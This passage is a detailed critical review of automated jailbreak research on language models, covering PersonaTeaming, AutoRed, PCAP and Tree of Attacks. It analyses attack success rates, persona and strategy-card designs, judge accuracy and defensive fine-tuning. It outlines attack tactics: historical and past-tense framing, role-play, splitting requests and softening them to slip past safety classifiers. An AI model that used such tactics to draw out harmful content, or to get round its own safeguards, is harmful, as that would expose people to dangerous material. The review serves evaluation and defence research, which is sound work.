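| With historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| With yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| With generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| With generated users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
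| Generated experts, no RainbowPlus instructions | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Generated users, no RainbowPlus instructions | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The historical revisionist persona raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered the diversity score from 0.61 to 0.51. Generated experts reached an ASR of 0.23 with a diversity score of 0.62, which looks like the better trade-off. Deng and colleagues concluded that every persona condition added to RainbowPlus outperformed RainbowPlus alone, both per attempt and in the share of successful rounds, but the yoga instructor succeeded in only 40% of rounds, against 44% for the baseline.

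The gains for everyday-user personas are also small enough to be chance. A rise from 0.11 to 0.13 is about 40 extra successes in 2,000 attempts, or roughly two standard errors if the attempts were independent. If they had been, an 11% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 69% of ten-prompt rounds, but only 44% had one. The successes were therefore clustered, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Neither paper reports how much success rates varied across repeated runs.

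Generated experts doubled the ASR, but they raised the number of rounds with any success only from 88 to 94. The average number of successes in those rounds rose from about 2.5 to 4.9, so the generated experts mostly found more working versions of an attack in rounds that already had one. The historical revisionist succeeded in 156 rounds. Each round targets a combination of harm and style, so a tester who wants to know how many combinations are weak might reasonably prefer the revisionist, despite its lower diversity score.

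All of this depends on GPT-4o's judgement of its own answers. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the judge was imperfect and suggested human labelling as a next step. In one published success, the stay-at-home mother persona asks for arguments for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. People could easily disagree about whether answering this is harmful, but an answer counts as much towards the ASR as instructions for building a weapon.

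### Results against six targets

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues added GPT-4o mini, two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models as targets, and kept GPT-4o as attacker and judge. The attack success rates (ASRs) for GPT-4o are identical to those from 2025, so the new evidence comes from the other five targets. The table gives the ASR per attempt for each target, then the published averages.

| Target | RainbowPlus | Strategist | Revisionist | Mother | Yoga instructor | Generated experts | Generated users |
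|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
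| Mean ASR | 0.153 | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.223 | 0.160 |
| Mean diversity score | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.670 |

Generated experts had a higher average ASR than the baseline (0.223 against 0.153) and a higher average diversity score (0.632 against 0.592). Generated users had the highest average diversity score, 0.670, but their average ASR of 0.160 was close to the baseline's. They also had the widest spread on both embedding distances, so their lead in variety doesn't depend on word choice alone.

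The two fixed user personas, a mother and a yoga instructor, had success rates of 0.143 and 0.133, both below the baseline. This is evidence against the 2025 claim that adding any of the personas to RainbowPlus makes attacks more successful. On present evidence, expert personas usually help, while everyday ones may have no effect or lower the success rate.

In Deng and colleagues' results, the mother persona did worse than the baseline on all three smaller models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and better only on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. The yoga instructor beat the baseline only on GPT-4o. These results seem to contradict their suggestion that everyday personas work on smaller models and become less effective against more robust ones. The 2025 test happened to use the most favourable target for everyday personas.

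The benefit of expert personas varies by model family. The historical revisionist persona added 12 to 17 percentage points on the GPT and Qwen models but only 3 on each Gemini model. Generated experts added nothing on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deng and colleagues grouped the targets into open and closed models, then into large and small ones, and concluded that their results generalise. Both groupings combine Gemini with other models, which hides the difference. Two Gemini models are too few to show whether Gemini models resist personas in general or only the ones tested.

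The published averages also seem to understate how much a fixed persona reduces variety. The diversity scores for the six targets average 0.50 for the strategist and 0.54 for the revisionist, compared with the published 0.553 and 0.580. The averages for the mother and the yoga instructor are 0.53 and 0.61, also below the published figures. The averages for the baseline and for generated personas combined with RainbowPlus match the published ones to within rounding or come very close.

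Another test removed RainbowPlus's instructions about harms and styles, leaving only the generated personas to guide the attacker. Against Qwen2.5 72B, generated users had an ASR of 0.21, double the baseline's, and succeeded in 76% of rounds. However, their diversity score fell to 0.10, and Deng and colleagues found that the attacker had drifted back to prompts close to the seeds. Diversity dropped similarly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 0.09. Deng and colleagues concluded that the grid of harms and styles is essential for keeping persona-written prompts distinct. PersonaTeaming's variety thus depends heavily on a list that a person wrote in advance, although personas were meant to make that list less important.

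### Motives, circumstances and historical framing

To explain the difference between expert and user personas, Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and goals make attacks more successful, while details such as age, job, family and daily routine make prompts more varied. Expert personas state a motive and matching skills, and all of them raised the average attack success rate (ASR). User personas have more detail about everyday life, and generated user personas produced the most varied prompts.

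The four handwritten personas can't settle this. The experts differ from the users in motive, but also in profession, skill at persuasion, and how openly their descriptions mention manipulation. Any of these differences could have raised the ASR. The revisionist's stated motive is to challenge Western dominance in the writing of history, which has no obvious bearing on drugs, hacking or most of the other harms in the grid. The strategist has a more practical motive and a list of manipulative skills, but was less successful than the revisionist on every target except the two Gemini models, where the two personas differ by one point.

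The evidence on circumstances is no better. The mother's description has a lot of domestic detail, but her prompts were less varied on average than the baseline's. The yoga instructor's prompts were more varied than the baseline's according to the published average, but only slightly more varied according to the scores for individual targets. The results for generated users do support the idea, but the instructions for them differed from those for generated experts, and nearly every prompt used a new persona.

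A fair test would use four versions of each persona, with and without a motive and with and without the everyday detail, and keep the wording of the generator's instructions the same. It would need many personas, since two of each kind can't show whether a result comes from the kind of persona or from the individual persona.

There is also a simpler explanation for the best result. Deng and colleagues suggest that the revisionist historian may have succeeded by moving requests to an earlier era, which RainbowPlus already does with "historical scenarios", one of its ten attack styles. They say the persona led to a wider range of prompts than the attack style does, but none of their published examples comes from the revisionist, and the diversity score fell.

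The vocabulary of the successful prompts supports the simpler explanation. Deng and colleagues listed the ten terms that most distinguished successes from failures under four conditions. The list for RainbowPlus with no persona included "historical figures", "era" and "prohibition", while the list for the stay-at-home mother included "1920s", "great depression" and "prohibition era", along with "homemade" and "mom discreetly". Historical framing evidently worked without a historian persona, both when there was no persona and when the persona was a mother in present-day Texas.

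Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that framing can be effective without a persona. Rewriting harmful requests in the past tense raised GPT-4o's per-request ASR from 1% to 88%, given 20 attempts at each.

Some arithmetic shows that the style alone could account for the revisionist's 0.28. RainbowPlus picks its cells at random, so about one round in ten uses historical scenarios. If h is the success rate in those rounds and r the rate in all the others, then

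0.1h + 0.9r = 0.11

If the other nine styles succeeded 8% of the time, historical scenarios would have to succeed 38% of the time. An attacker with no persona that used historical scenarios in every round would then do better than the revisionist. The actual success rate of each style is unknown, but one more run with the style fixed and the persona removed would have tested this directly.

### Writing attacks from personas alone

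Seed prompts also limit variety, since a rewrite usually stays close to the original request. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) therefore used none. It started with 200,000 short personas from a public collection that a language model had created from web text. The researchers gave these one at a time to Mistral Large 2, which they chose partly because it seldom refuses, and asked for a single-line question that would indirectly draw out risky information. The model wrote ten questions for each persona, two million in all.

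Testing two million questions on several models would take a lot of computation, so Diao and colleagues trained a model to predict which questions would draw unsafe answers. They sent 50,000 of the questions to six small target models and gave each question a point for every answer that the judge, Llama Guard 2, classified as unsafe. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model, the verifier, to predict this score from the question's text. In a simplified check, 68% of the questions with a predicted score above 3 actually scored above 3. The 820 questions with a predicted score of 6 became the Hard set, and the 6,342 with a predicted score of 5 became the Medium set.

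Low-scoring questions went back to the attacker to be made subtler. From 50,000 questions that had scored 0, the first round of revision produced 618 with a predicted score of 5 or 6. The revised questions worked on GPT-4o 61.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the originals. That gap overstates the effect of revision, because the verifier had selected the revised questions for high scores and the originals for low ones.

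The Hard set succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although neither model was among the six used to train the verifier. The Medium set succeeded on 78% and 29%, respectively. ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks, succeeded on 75% and 10%. A collection of plain harmful requests hardly worked.

Those rates cover only two selected sets, which together make up 0.36% of the two million questions the attacker wrote. Diao and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o gave a harmful answer at each predicted score, from 0.6% at score 0 to 82% at score 6. Applying these rates to the scores of 100,000 unfiltered questions gives an estimated overall ASR of about 1.7%. AutoRed is therefore better seen as a way to find rare effective questions than as an attacker that usually succeeds.

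For comparison with the 100,000 questions written with personas, the attacker wrote another 100,000 without one, and the verifier scored both sets.

| Predicted score | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 373 | 26 |
| 2 to 4 | 961 | 1,108 |
| 1 | 10,102 | 22,359 |
| 0 | 88,564 | 76,507 |

Personas produced 14 times as many questions in the top group, which Diao and colleagues took as evidence that personas make the search more efficient. That is true for a tester who keeps only the best questions. But according to the verifier, questions written without personas were about twice as likely to draw an unsafe answer from at least one target, and their average score was higher (0.25 against 0.15), so whether personas helped depends on where the tester sets the cut-off.

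Even the advantage at the top may not come from imagining a person. Without a persona, the attacker answered the same instruction 100,000 times, with nothing to suggest a new subject. A persona introduces subjects such as satellites, concrete or veterinary medicine. A random list of topics might have helped as much, but the comparison didn't include one. The verifier may also favour persona-written questions, because its training text opened with a description of the speaker.

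AutoRed's final prompt opens with a statement of who is asking, followed by the question, so the target sees a stated identity as well as a question that a persona helped to write. A tester could separate the two effects by deleting the opening statement and sending the question again.

It is also unclear how harmful the successes are. In one published example from the Hard set, an engineer asks about neglected weaknesses in satellite communications, and GPT-4o lists common ones with a remedy for each. Llama Guard 2 rated only 18% of the Hard questions unsafe in themselves. Diao and colleagues take this to mean that the questions hide their intent well, but many may instead be ordinary professional questions with acceptable answers.

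The judge had a reported F1 score of 0.83 when compared with three human experts on 200 examples. F1 combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe answers that the judge finds. A high F1 is easy to get when most answers are unsafe. If 80% were unsafe, a judge that labeled every answer unsafe would score 0.89. Without the experts' count of unsafe answers, 0.83 is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

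The results on variety also need careful reading, because they mostly reflect the range of topics. The average embedding distance between questions was 0.83 for the Hard set and 0.80 for the Medium set, compared with 0.67 for the best rival, but these averages pool questions about every subject the personas brought up. The published examples share one approach, in which someone with a plausible reason asks a plausible question, so a count of tactics might show little variety.

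Diao and colleagues also used the Hard set of questions as seed prompts for two existing attack methods. In their reported figures, success rates fell in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 28 percentage points, although they wrote that success consistently improved.

Training on the questions had a much larger effect. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 Medium questions paired with refusals, plus 7,000 general examples. The ASR fell from 70% to 0.4% on the Hard set and from 45% to 19% on ReNeLLM's prompts, while general ability barely changed. But a model could achieve the Hard set result by learning to refuse anyone who states a profession and asks a technical question. The published results include no harmless questions in the same format, which would be needed to test for this. Diao and colleagues seem aware of the risk, since they plan to randomly omit the persona from some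 future test prompts.

The choice of attacker model also matters. In a smaller trial, Mistral Large produced 1,944 questions with a predicted score of 5 or 6, and the much smaller Mistral 7B produced 4,512. Llama 3 8B, which has stronger safety training, produced none. As models become less likely to write attacks, fewer will be usable for this work.

### Which personas succeeded

PersonaTeaming reports success rates for its fixed personas, but it has only four. AutoRed tried 200,000, enough in principle to show which kinds of people make effective attackers. Diao and colleagues sorted the 820 Hard questions by the persona behind them. Healthcare and wellness accounted for 21%, construction for 19% and manufacturing for 14%. Half the questions came from personas with advanced skills, and only 57 came from beginners. Nearly all the personas had a neutral or positive attitude, and 2% had a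 negative one.

Diao and colleagues read these shares as evidence about risk: healthcare is a sensitive field, and advanced users ask specialised questions that invite harmful answers. But the shares aren't adjusted for how often the attacker tried each kind of persona. If a fifth of the 200,000 personas worked in healthcare, they would supply about a fifth of the Hard set even if a medical background made no difference. The useful figure is a ratio:

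relative success = share of the Hard set / share of all personas tried

A ratio of 1 means that kind of persona did as well as average. For healthcare personas, the ratio would be 2.1 if they made up 10% of the collection and 0.5 if they made up 40%. Each kind's share of the collection is missing, but it could be estimated with little effort by sorting a random sample of a few thousand personas in the same way.

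Beginners wrote 7% of the Hard set and experts wrote 50%, but how well beginners did depends on how much of the whole collection they wrote. If they wrote 3% of it, they did more than twice as well as the average persona, and if they wrote 30%, they did about a quarter as well.

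## Experiments that combine personas with assigned attack strategies

PersonaTeaming, in which Deng and colleagues added personas to an existing search, chose attack tactics at random from a grid. Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP), which Morasso and colleagues at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin published in May 2026, assigns tactics to each persona and runs a separate search for each persona. With one attacker model, the share of attack goals reached rose from 57.7% to 97.3%. But PCAP changes several things at once, and the personas seem to account for only a small part of that rise. A companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026), reports the same experiment and also describes training models on the resulting prompts.

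### The tree search that PCAP extends

PCAP extends a method that Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). The attacker model writes several variations of a harmful request. An evaluator model deletes those that no longer ask for the same information, and the rest go to the target model. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and the attacker writes new variations of each based on the target's reply and the score. The search ends when a prompt succeeds or after a set number of rounds.

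Morasso and colleagues limited each search to 3 variations per prompt (b), 10 prompts kept after each round (W) and 10 rounds (D). With these settings, a search can generate up to 249 prompts: 3 in the first round, 9 in the second, 27 in the third and 30 in each of the other seven. The averages were much lower, between 30 and 70 queries per goal, because the evaluator deletes some prompts and the search ends when an attack succeeds.

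Mehrotra and colleagues achieved 90% of 50 attack goals against GPT-4, using an average of 28.8 queries per goal. An earlier method, which refines a single chain of prompts without branching, achieved 60% with an average of 37.7 queries.

### How PCAP adds personas and tactics

PCAP starts by generating N personas, written π_1 to π_N. A language model receives random demographic details from a software library and adds a job, an income, areas of expertise, hobbies and an often theatrical life story. It writes two characters each time, one of them meant to have questionable morals, and the program keeps only that one. The companion paper nevertheless gives doctors and students as typical personas.

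A second model then restates the goal g to suit persona i:

g̃_i = R(g, π_i)

Next, the program draws a random set of strategy cards, Σ_i, for each persona from a pool of twelve. The cards cover tactics such as role-play, historical settings, misspelling and splitting a request into parts. Each card has a short description and two examples, with a reason each example should work. The attacker's instructions require it to use the assigned tactics and no others, though it may combine them.

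Every persona then runs its own tree search. From a prompt p in search i, the attacker writes new variations

A(h(p), r(p) | π_i, g̃_i, Σ_i)

where h(p) is the conversation so far and r(p) is the score of the last answer. Ordinary Tree of Attacks has the same structure, but its attacker receives the original goal and two fixed examples of tactics in place of the three terms after the bar. The searches run in parallel, and all of them stop in the first round in which any persona succeeds.

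### Results for five attacker models

Morasso and colleagues targeted GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because it is hard to attack. They took 50 goals from AdvBench, used six personas with two cards each for every goal, and repeated the experiment three times. The baseline was a single Tree of Attacks search with the same b, W and D. Each table cell gives the baseline's figure, then PCAP's. The last column is the average number of queries divided by the prompt yield.

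| Attacker model | ASR per goal | Prompt yield | Queries per goal | Queries per successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 0.72 → 2.98 | 56 → 90 | 78 → 30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 1.05 → 1.98 | 37 → 169 | 35 → 85 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 0.43 → 2.41 | 69 → 136 | 162 → 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100% | 1.24 → 4.18 | 30 → 88 | 24 → 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 0.79 → 2.49 | 53 → 99 | 67 → 40 |

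PCAP reached more goals and found more working prompts with every attacker. The weakest attackers gained the most. All five ended within three points of 100%, so these 50 goals are too easy to show which attacker would benefit most from further changes. Llama was limited to 98% because it refused to work on one goal, about child sexual abuse material.

Morasso and colleagues call PCAP highly cost-effective. With Llama, it needed 30 queries per successful prompt, compared with 78 for the baseline. With Granite 3.3 8B it needed 85, compared with 35, and with Kimi the number hardly changed. The method looks less efficient for a tester who needs only one working prompt per goal. When queries are divided by the share of goals reached, PCAP lowers the result from 97 to 93 with Llama but raises it from 42 to 171 with Granite 3.3 8B, from 32 to 88 with Kimi, and from 77 to 100 with Mixtral.

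The higher prompt yield comes partly from the stopping rule. The searches stop at the first round with a success, so the yield mostly counts the successes in that round, and six searches try more prompts in that round than one search does. PCAP also needed fewer rounds to find its first success, but the fastest of six searches will usually succeed sooner than a single search, with or without personas.

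The 6.5% success rate per attempt given earlier for Llama also needs correcting. It is based on 437 successes in a pool of 6,740 prompts, but the average of 90 queries per goal implies about 13,500 queries over the three runs. The success rate across all those queries is about 3.3%.

### How much the tactics became more even

Much of the drop in chi-square reported earlier, from 6.38 to 1.87, follows from PCAP's design, which assigns cards at random and forbids tactics that are not on them. This design may suit a tester who wants to cover a list of tactics, but the drop doesn't show that personas lead an attacker to new ones.

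Morasso and colleagues also changed the labelling model's instructions after seeing its early results. Many PCAP prompts opened with "As a [job]", and the model classified 20% to 25% of the prompts as role-play, often wrongly. The new instructions corrected this but also raised the share of role-play among the baseline's prompts. Both changes would have widened the gap between the two chi-square figures. The correction may well be right, and a person could check it by labelling a sample without knowing which method wrote each prompt.

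The published measures of wording and meaning cover only PCAP. The baseline found about one successful prompt per goal, which left few pairs of prompts to compare.

### Separating the cards from the personas

Morasso and colleagues ran two intermediate versions, one with cards but no personas and one with six personas but no cards. For Llama, adding cards alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 34.7 percentage points, to about 92%, and barely changed the prompt yield. Adding personas alone raised the yield by 1.42 prompts per goal. For Granite 3.3 8B, cards alone raised the ASR by 7.3 points, and personas alone raised the yield by 0.42 prompts per goal.

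In this comparison, the full method gained 37.0 points with Llama and 9.9 with Granite 3.3 8B. Adding personas to the cards therefore added 2.3 points with Llama and 2.6 with Granite, or a little more than one goal out of 50. Using Llama's 39.6-point gain from the main results instead raises the personas' share to 4.9 points. Gains this small could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from telling the attacker which tactics to use.

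The personas may have had little room to help, since the cards had already brought Llama above 90%. Harder goals or a stronger target could show a larger effect. The main evidence for the personas is their effect on yield, but this is also the hardest result to interpret, because the version with six personas appears to have run six searches and the version with only cards just one. More searches would raise the yield even without personas, for the reason given above, and there was no test of six searches without personas.

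With three personas and two cards each, Granite 3.3 8B reached 87.3% of goals, slightly fewer than the baseline's 88.7%, but with six personas it reached 98.7%. Each added persona also adds a search, so this rise could come from the personas, the searches or both. Giving each persona three or four cards instead of two made little difference.

### Six searches against one

For six independent baseline searches with Llama, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an ASR of

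1 − (1 − 0.577)^6 ≈ 0.994

By this calculation, restarting the ordinary search five times would do better than PCAP. But 99.4% is an upper bound, because it assumes all goals are equally difficult. If the baseline always reached some goals and never reached the rest, restarts would leave the ASR at 57.7%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for the cases in between. They let the success probability vary from goal to goal according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/(α + β). For a whole number N of attempts, the expected share of goals still unreached is

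(β/(α + β)) × ((β + 1)/(α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1))

A smaller α + β means that more goals are either very easy or very hard. If a whole search counts as one attempt and the mean stays at 0.577, six searches would reach 96% of goals when the sum is 5 and 83% when it is 1.

The variation between the three baseline runs suggests which case is closer. If all 50 goals had the same 57.7% chance of success with Llama, the ASR would have a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. The actual figure was only 1.15 points, which suggests that largely the same goals succeeded each time and that restarts would help much less than the simple calculation implies. With Mixtral, the standard deviation was 5.7 points, close to the 6.5 expected if all goals were equally difficult, so restarts might help a lot. Three runs are too few to be sure of either result. Counting the goals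 that succeeded in at least one of the three runs would show directly how much restarts help, using existing data.

Another published experiment comes closer to comparing attackers that use a similar number of queries. To save queries, Morasso and colleagues tried a filter that discards any prompt too similar to another before it reaches the target. With the filter, two of the three attackers tested used close to the baseline's average number of queries.

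| Attacker model | Baseline queries per goal | Filtered PCAP queries per goal | Baseline ASR per goal | Filtered PCAP ASR per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 61.8 | 57.7% | 94.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 69.5 | 70.0 | 41.0% | 96.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 37.2 | 95.6 | 88.7% | 87.3% |

For Llama and Granite 4.0 H Tiny, it is hard to attribute the whole gain to extra queries. For Granite 3.3 8B, PCAP used more than twice as many queries and did no better. However, similar average query counts don't mean the methods had the same query limit. Six searches stop quickly on an easy goal but can use up to six times as many queries as one search on a hard goal. The comparison also doesn't show how much the personas contributed, since the filtered version had persona cards too.

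### The case for equal query budgets

Mehrotra and colleagues faced the same problem in 2023 when they tested whether branching helped. They compared a branching search with a version that follows a single chain of prompts. Because one chain uses far fewer queries than a branching search, they ran it 40 times for each goal and counted the goal as reached if any run succeeded. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the branching search reached 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries, while the repeated chains reached 48% with an average of 33.1.

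PCAP had no comparable test. In part of the companion paper, Morasso and colleagues projected the results of several baseline searches instead of running them. They based the projection on the baseline's best ratio of prompts to queries, the one for Granite 3.3 8B. This assumes that each further search is as productive as the first, which is doubtful if the goals that were hard in the first search remain hard in later ones.

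The number of queries an attacker gets can determine which attack looks best. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals. They included *X-Teaming* (2025), in which a planner writes up to 50 attack plans per goal, each combining a persona with a context and an approach. Zhang and colleagues first gave every attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then allowed ten exchanges with no restarts.

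With the smaller budget, X-Teaming's per-goal attack success rate fell from 87.9% to 71.7% on GPT-4o, from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5, and by 21 and 31 points on two Llama 3 models. Crescendo's rate changed by no more than 5 points on any of the four targets. Crescendo always uses the same broad plan, gradually leading a harmless conversation towards the goal. When Zhang and colleagues also required three judges to agree on each success, Crescendo had the higher rate on three targets and X-Teaming had the higher rate on GPT-5.

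They also compared two ways of producing variety across repeated runs. Crescendo's prompt generator used the same plan every time and relied on random word choice, while X-Teaming's started each run with a different plan. The rest of the attack was the same. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming improved more slowly, but the two ended at similar levels. This is evidence that an attacker can succeed without a large set of written personas or plans, although the single plan was also paired with the stronger prompt generator. The success rates don't show how varied the attacks were, since two attackers can reach the same goals in very different ways.

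Even repeating the original request can be hard to beat. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so these results call for some caution. They recommend that any new attack scored by its best result in many attempts should first beat simple repetition.

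The ranking of attacks can depend on the query budget, so comparing them at a single fixed budget is not enough either. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that randomly changed the text did worse than a trained attacker against GPT-4.1 mini on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Plotting success against the number of queries would show such changes in ranking.

A fair test of PCAP would compare four versions with personas and cards, personas only, cards only, and neither. Each version would run six searches under the same limit on total queries. Some of the searches without personas should also receive a random topic, a control missing from both the PCAP and AutoRed experiments.

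### A leftover instruction in the baseline

Tree of Attacks instructs its attacker to elicit an answer that opens by agreeing to help. Morasso and colleagues call this opening the target string. They noticed that some attackers, Kimi in particular, kept copying it into their prompts, so they removed it from PCAP's instructions and ran PCAP again. The main results come from this improved version.

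The published before-and-after comparison covers only PCAP. Morasso and colleagues attribute some features of the baseline's tactics to the string, which suggests the baseline still had it. If so, the fair comparison is between the baseline and the version of PCAP that kept the string.

| Attacker model | Baseline ASR per goal | PCAP ASR with target string | PCAP ASR without it | Queries per successful prompt: baseline | Queries per successful prompt: PCAP with target string |
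|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 78 | 54 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 81.2% | 98.7% | 35 | 211 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 162 | 142 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 24 | 51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 67 | 75 |

In this comparison, PCAP did worse than the baseline with Granite 3.3 8B, despite using about seven times as many queries per goal. Its advantage is almost unchanged with Llama, and smaller but still large with Granite 4.0 H Tiny and Mixtral. PCAP no longer uses fewer queries per successful prompt with Mixtral and Kimi.

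Removing the string from the baseline as well would settle the matter. The removal might help the baseline more than it helped PCAP, since the baseline had more room to improve.

### Whether the restated goals are easier

PCAP also changes what the attacker asks for. The model that restates the goal has to fit it to the persona's life and avoid triggering the target's defences. The published instructions don't require the new version to be as harmful as the original. GPT-OSS 120B refused to restate the goals, so Morasso and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, which also has safety training and could soften a request without refusing it.

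In Tree of Attacks, the evaluator compares each prompt with the original goal and deletes those that are off-topic. In PCAP's published algorithm, it compares them with the restated goal, so a prompt can match that goal exactly and still be far from the original. The judge's instructions also include the goal, but the published description doesn't specify which version. If it is the restated one, PCAP could be credited with a success when the target model answers an easier request, while the baseline succeeds only when the target answers the original.

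One published prompt, meant to show how PCAP combines tactics, asks how people used to write letters exposing a company that dumped waste. A helpful answer could be entirely harmless. One example can't show how often this happens, but the final answers need to be checked against the original goals to catch such cases.

The tests on other safety systems raise the same doubt. Morasso and colleagues ran all the prompts, including those that had failed against GPT-OSS 120B, through two classifiers that flag unsafe content. Depending on the attacker, between 29% and 55% got past Llama Guard 3, and between 14% and 33% got past Granite Guardian 3.3. Of the prompts that had worked against GPT-OSS 120B, 66% to 96% also got past Llama Guard 3. They interpret this as evidence that the attacks exploit weaknesses common to many systems. But a classifier should let harmless prompts through, so the same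 pattern would appear if the attackers had softened the requests until they were harmless.

A human could check this by comparing a random sample of restated goals with the originals, without knowing which restated goals led to successful attacks. Rejudging all the existing answers against the original goals would be even better and would require no new attacks.

### One model as persona writer, target and judge

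GPT-OSS 120B wrote the personas, answered the prompts and judged the answers. According to the companion paper, it also determined which prompts were off topic. The effect of this overlap is hard to predict. A model that gives an answer instead of refusing may also rate that answer as acceptable, which would hide successful attacks. Personas written by the target might also suit that target unusually well. Since both methods used the same target and judge, some of these errors should affect them equally.

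Morasso and colleagues checked a sample of the judge's decisions against one human annotator and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the annotator both label a share π of the answers as harmful. The annotator would then confirm this proportion of the judge's successes:

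κ + (1 − κ)π

The annotator would confirm about 83% of the successes if half the answers in the sample were harmful, and 67% if only 6.5% were, which means rejecting between a sixth and a third of them. Because there was only one annotator, there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed.

Such errors matter more for a method that makes more attempts, because one false success is enough to count a goal as reached. If the judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of answers, the chance of at least one false success is 24% in a series of 56 queries, 36% in a series of 90, and 57% in a series of 169. The search also stops at the first false success, even if later queries would have produced a real one.

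The error rate may also differ between the two methods. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate on single attempts is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly accepts. In their example, the true rate is 50% in both of two cases and the judge is 80% accurate in both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes. A persona's effect on tone could cause a difference like this. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each attack method, and the single kappa for PCAP doesn't do so.

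Rescoring the answers with a different judge, and having humans label a few hundred from each method, would remove most of this uncertainty. Llama's gain is probably too large to disappear, but Granite 3.3 8B's is only 10 points and could change considerably.

### Training models on the prompts

The companion paper tests whether the attacks can help defend a model. Morasso and colleagues collected 300 successful prompts, six for each of 50 goals, written by Llama 3.3 70B, Granite 4.0 H Tiny and Mixtral. They used these prompts to train adapters for three other target models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. In the training examples, which included no harmless prompts, the model refused each prompt and named the goal and the tactics behind it.

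They then tested the models on 400 jailbreak prompts written by people and 400 ordinary requests from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. They also reran PCAP on the trained models with three different attackers. The table gives results before and after training. The refusal figures are from the end of training, and the last column gives the range across the three attackers.

| Trained model | Human-written attacks refused | Harmless requests refused | ASR per goal in new PCAP attacks |
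|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 36.5% → 99.0% | 2.0% → 8.5% | 100% → 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% → 86.5% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 100% → 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.0% → 99.0% | 1.5% → 5.8% | 49–91% → 8–31% |

After training, all three models refused far more of the human-written attacks, which did not come from PCAP. This is good evidence that the training carried over to other kinds of attack. The companion paper's summary gives their refusal rate as 96% to 100%, but this is true only of Granite and Qwen.

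Training increased false refusals slightly for Llama and more for the other two models. Granite refused 34 of the 400 harmless requests after training, compared with 8 before. When training stopped after 1,000 steps instead of 2,500, Granite refused 26 harmless requests and still refused 397 of the 400 attacks. Morasso and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce false refusals.

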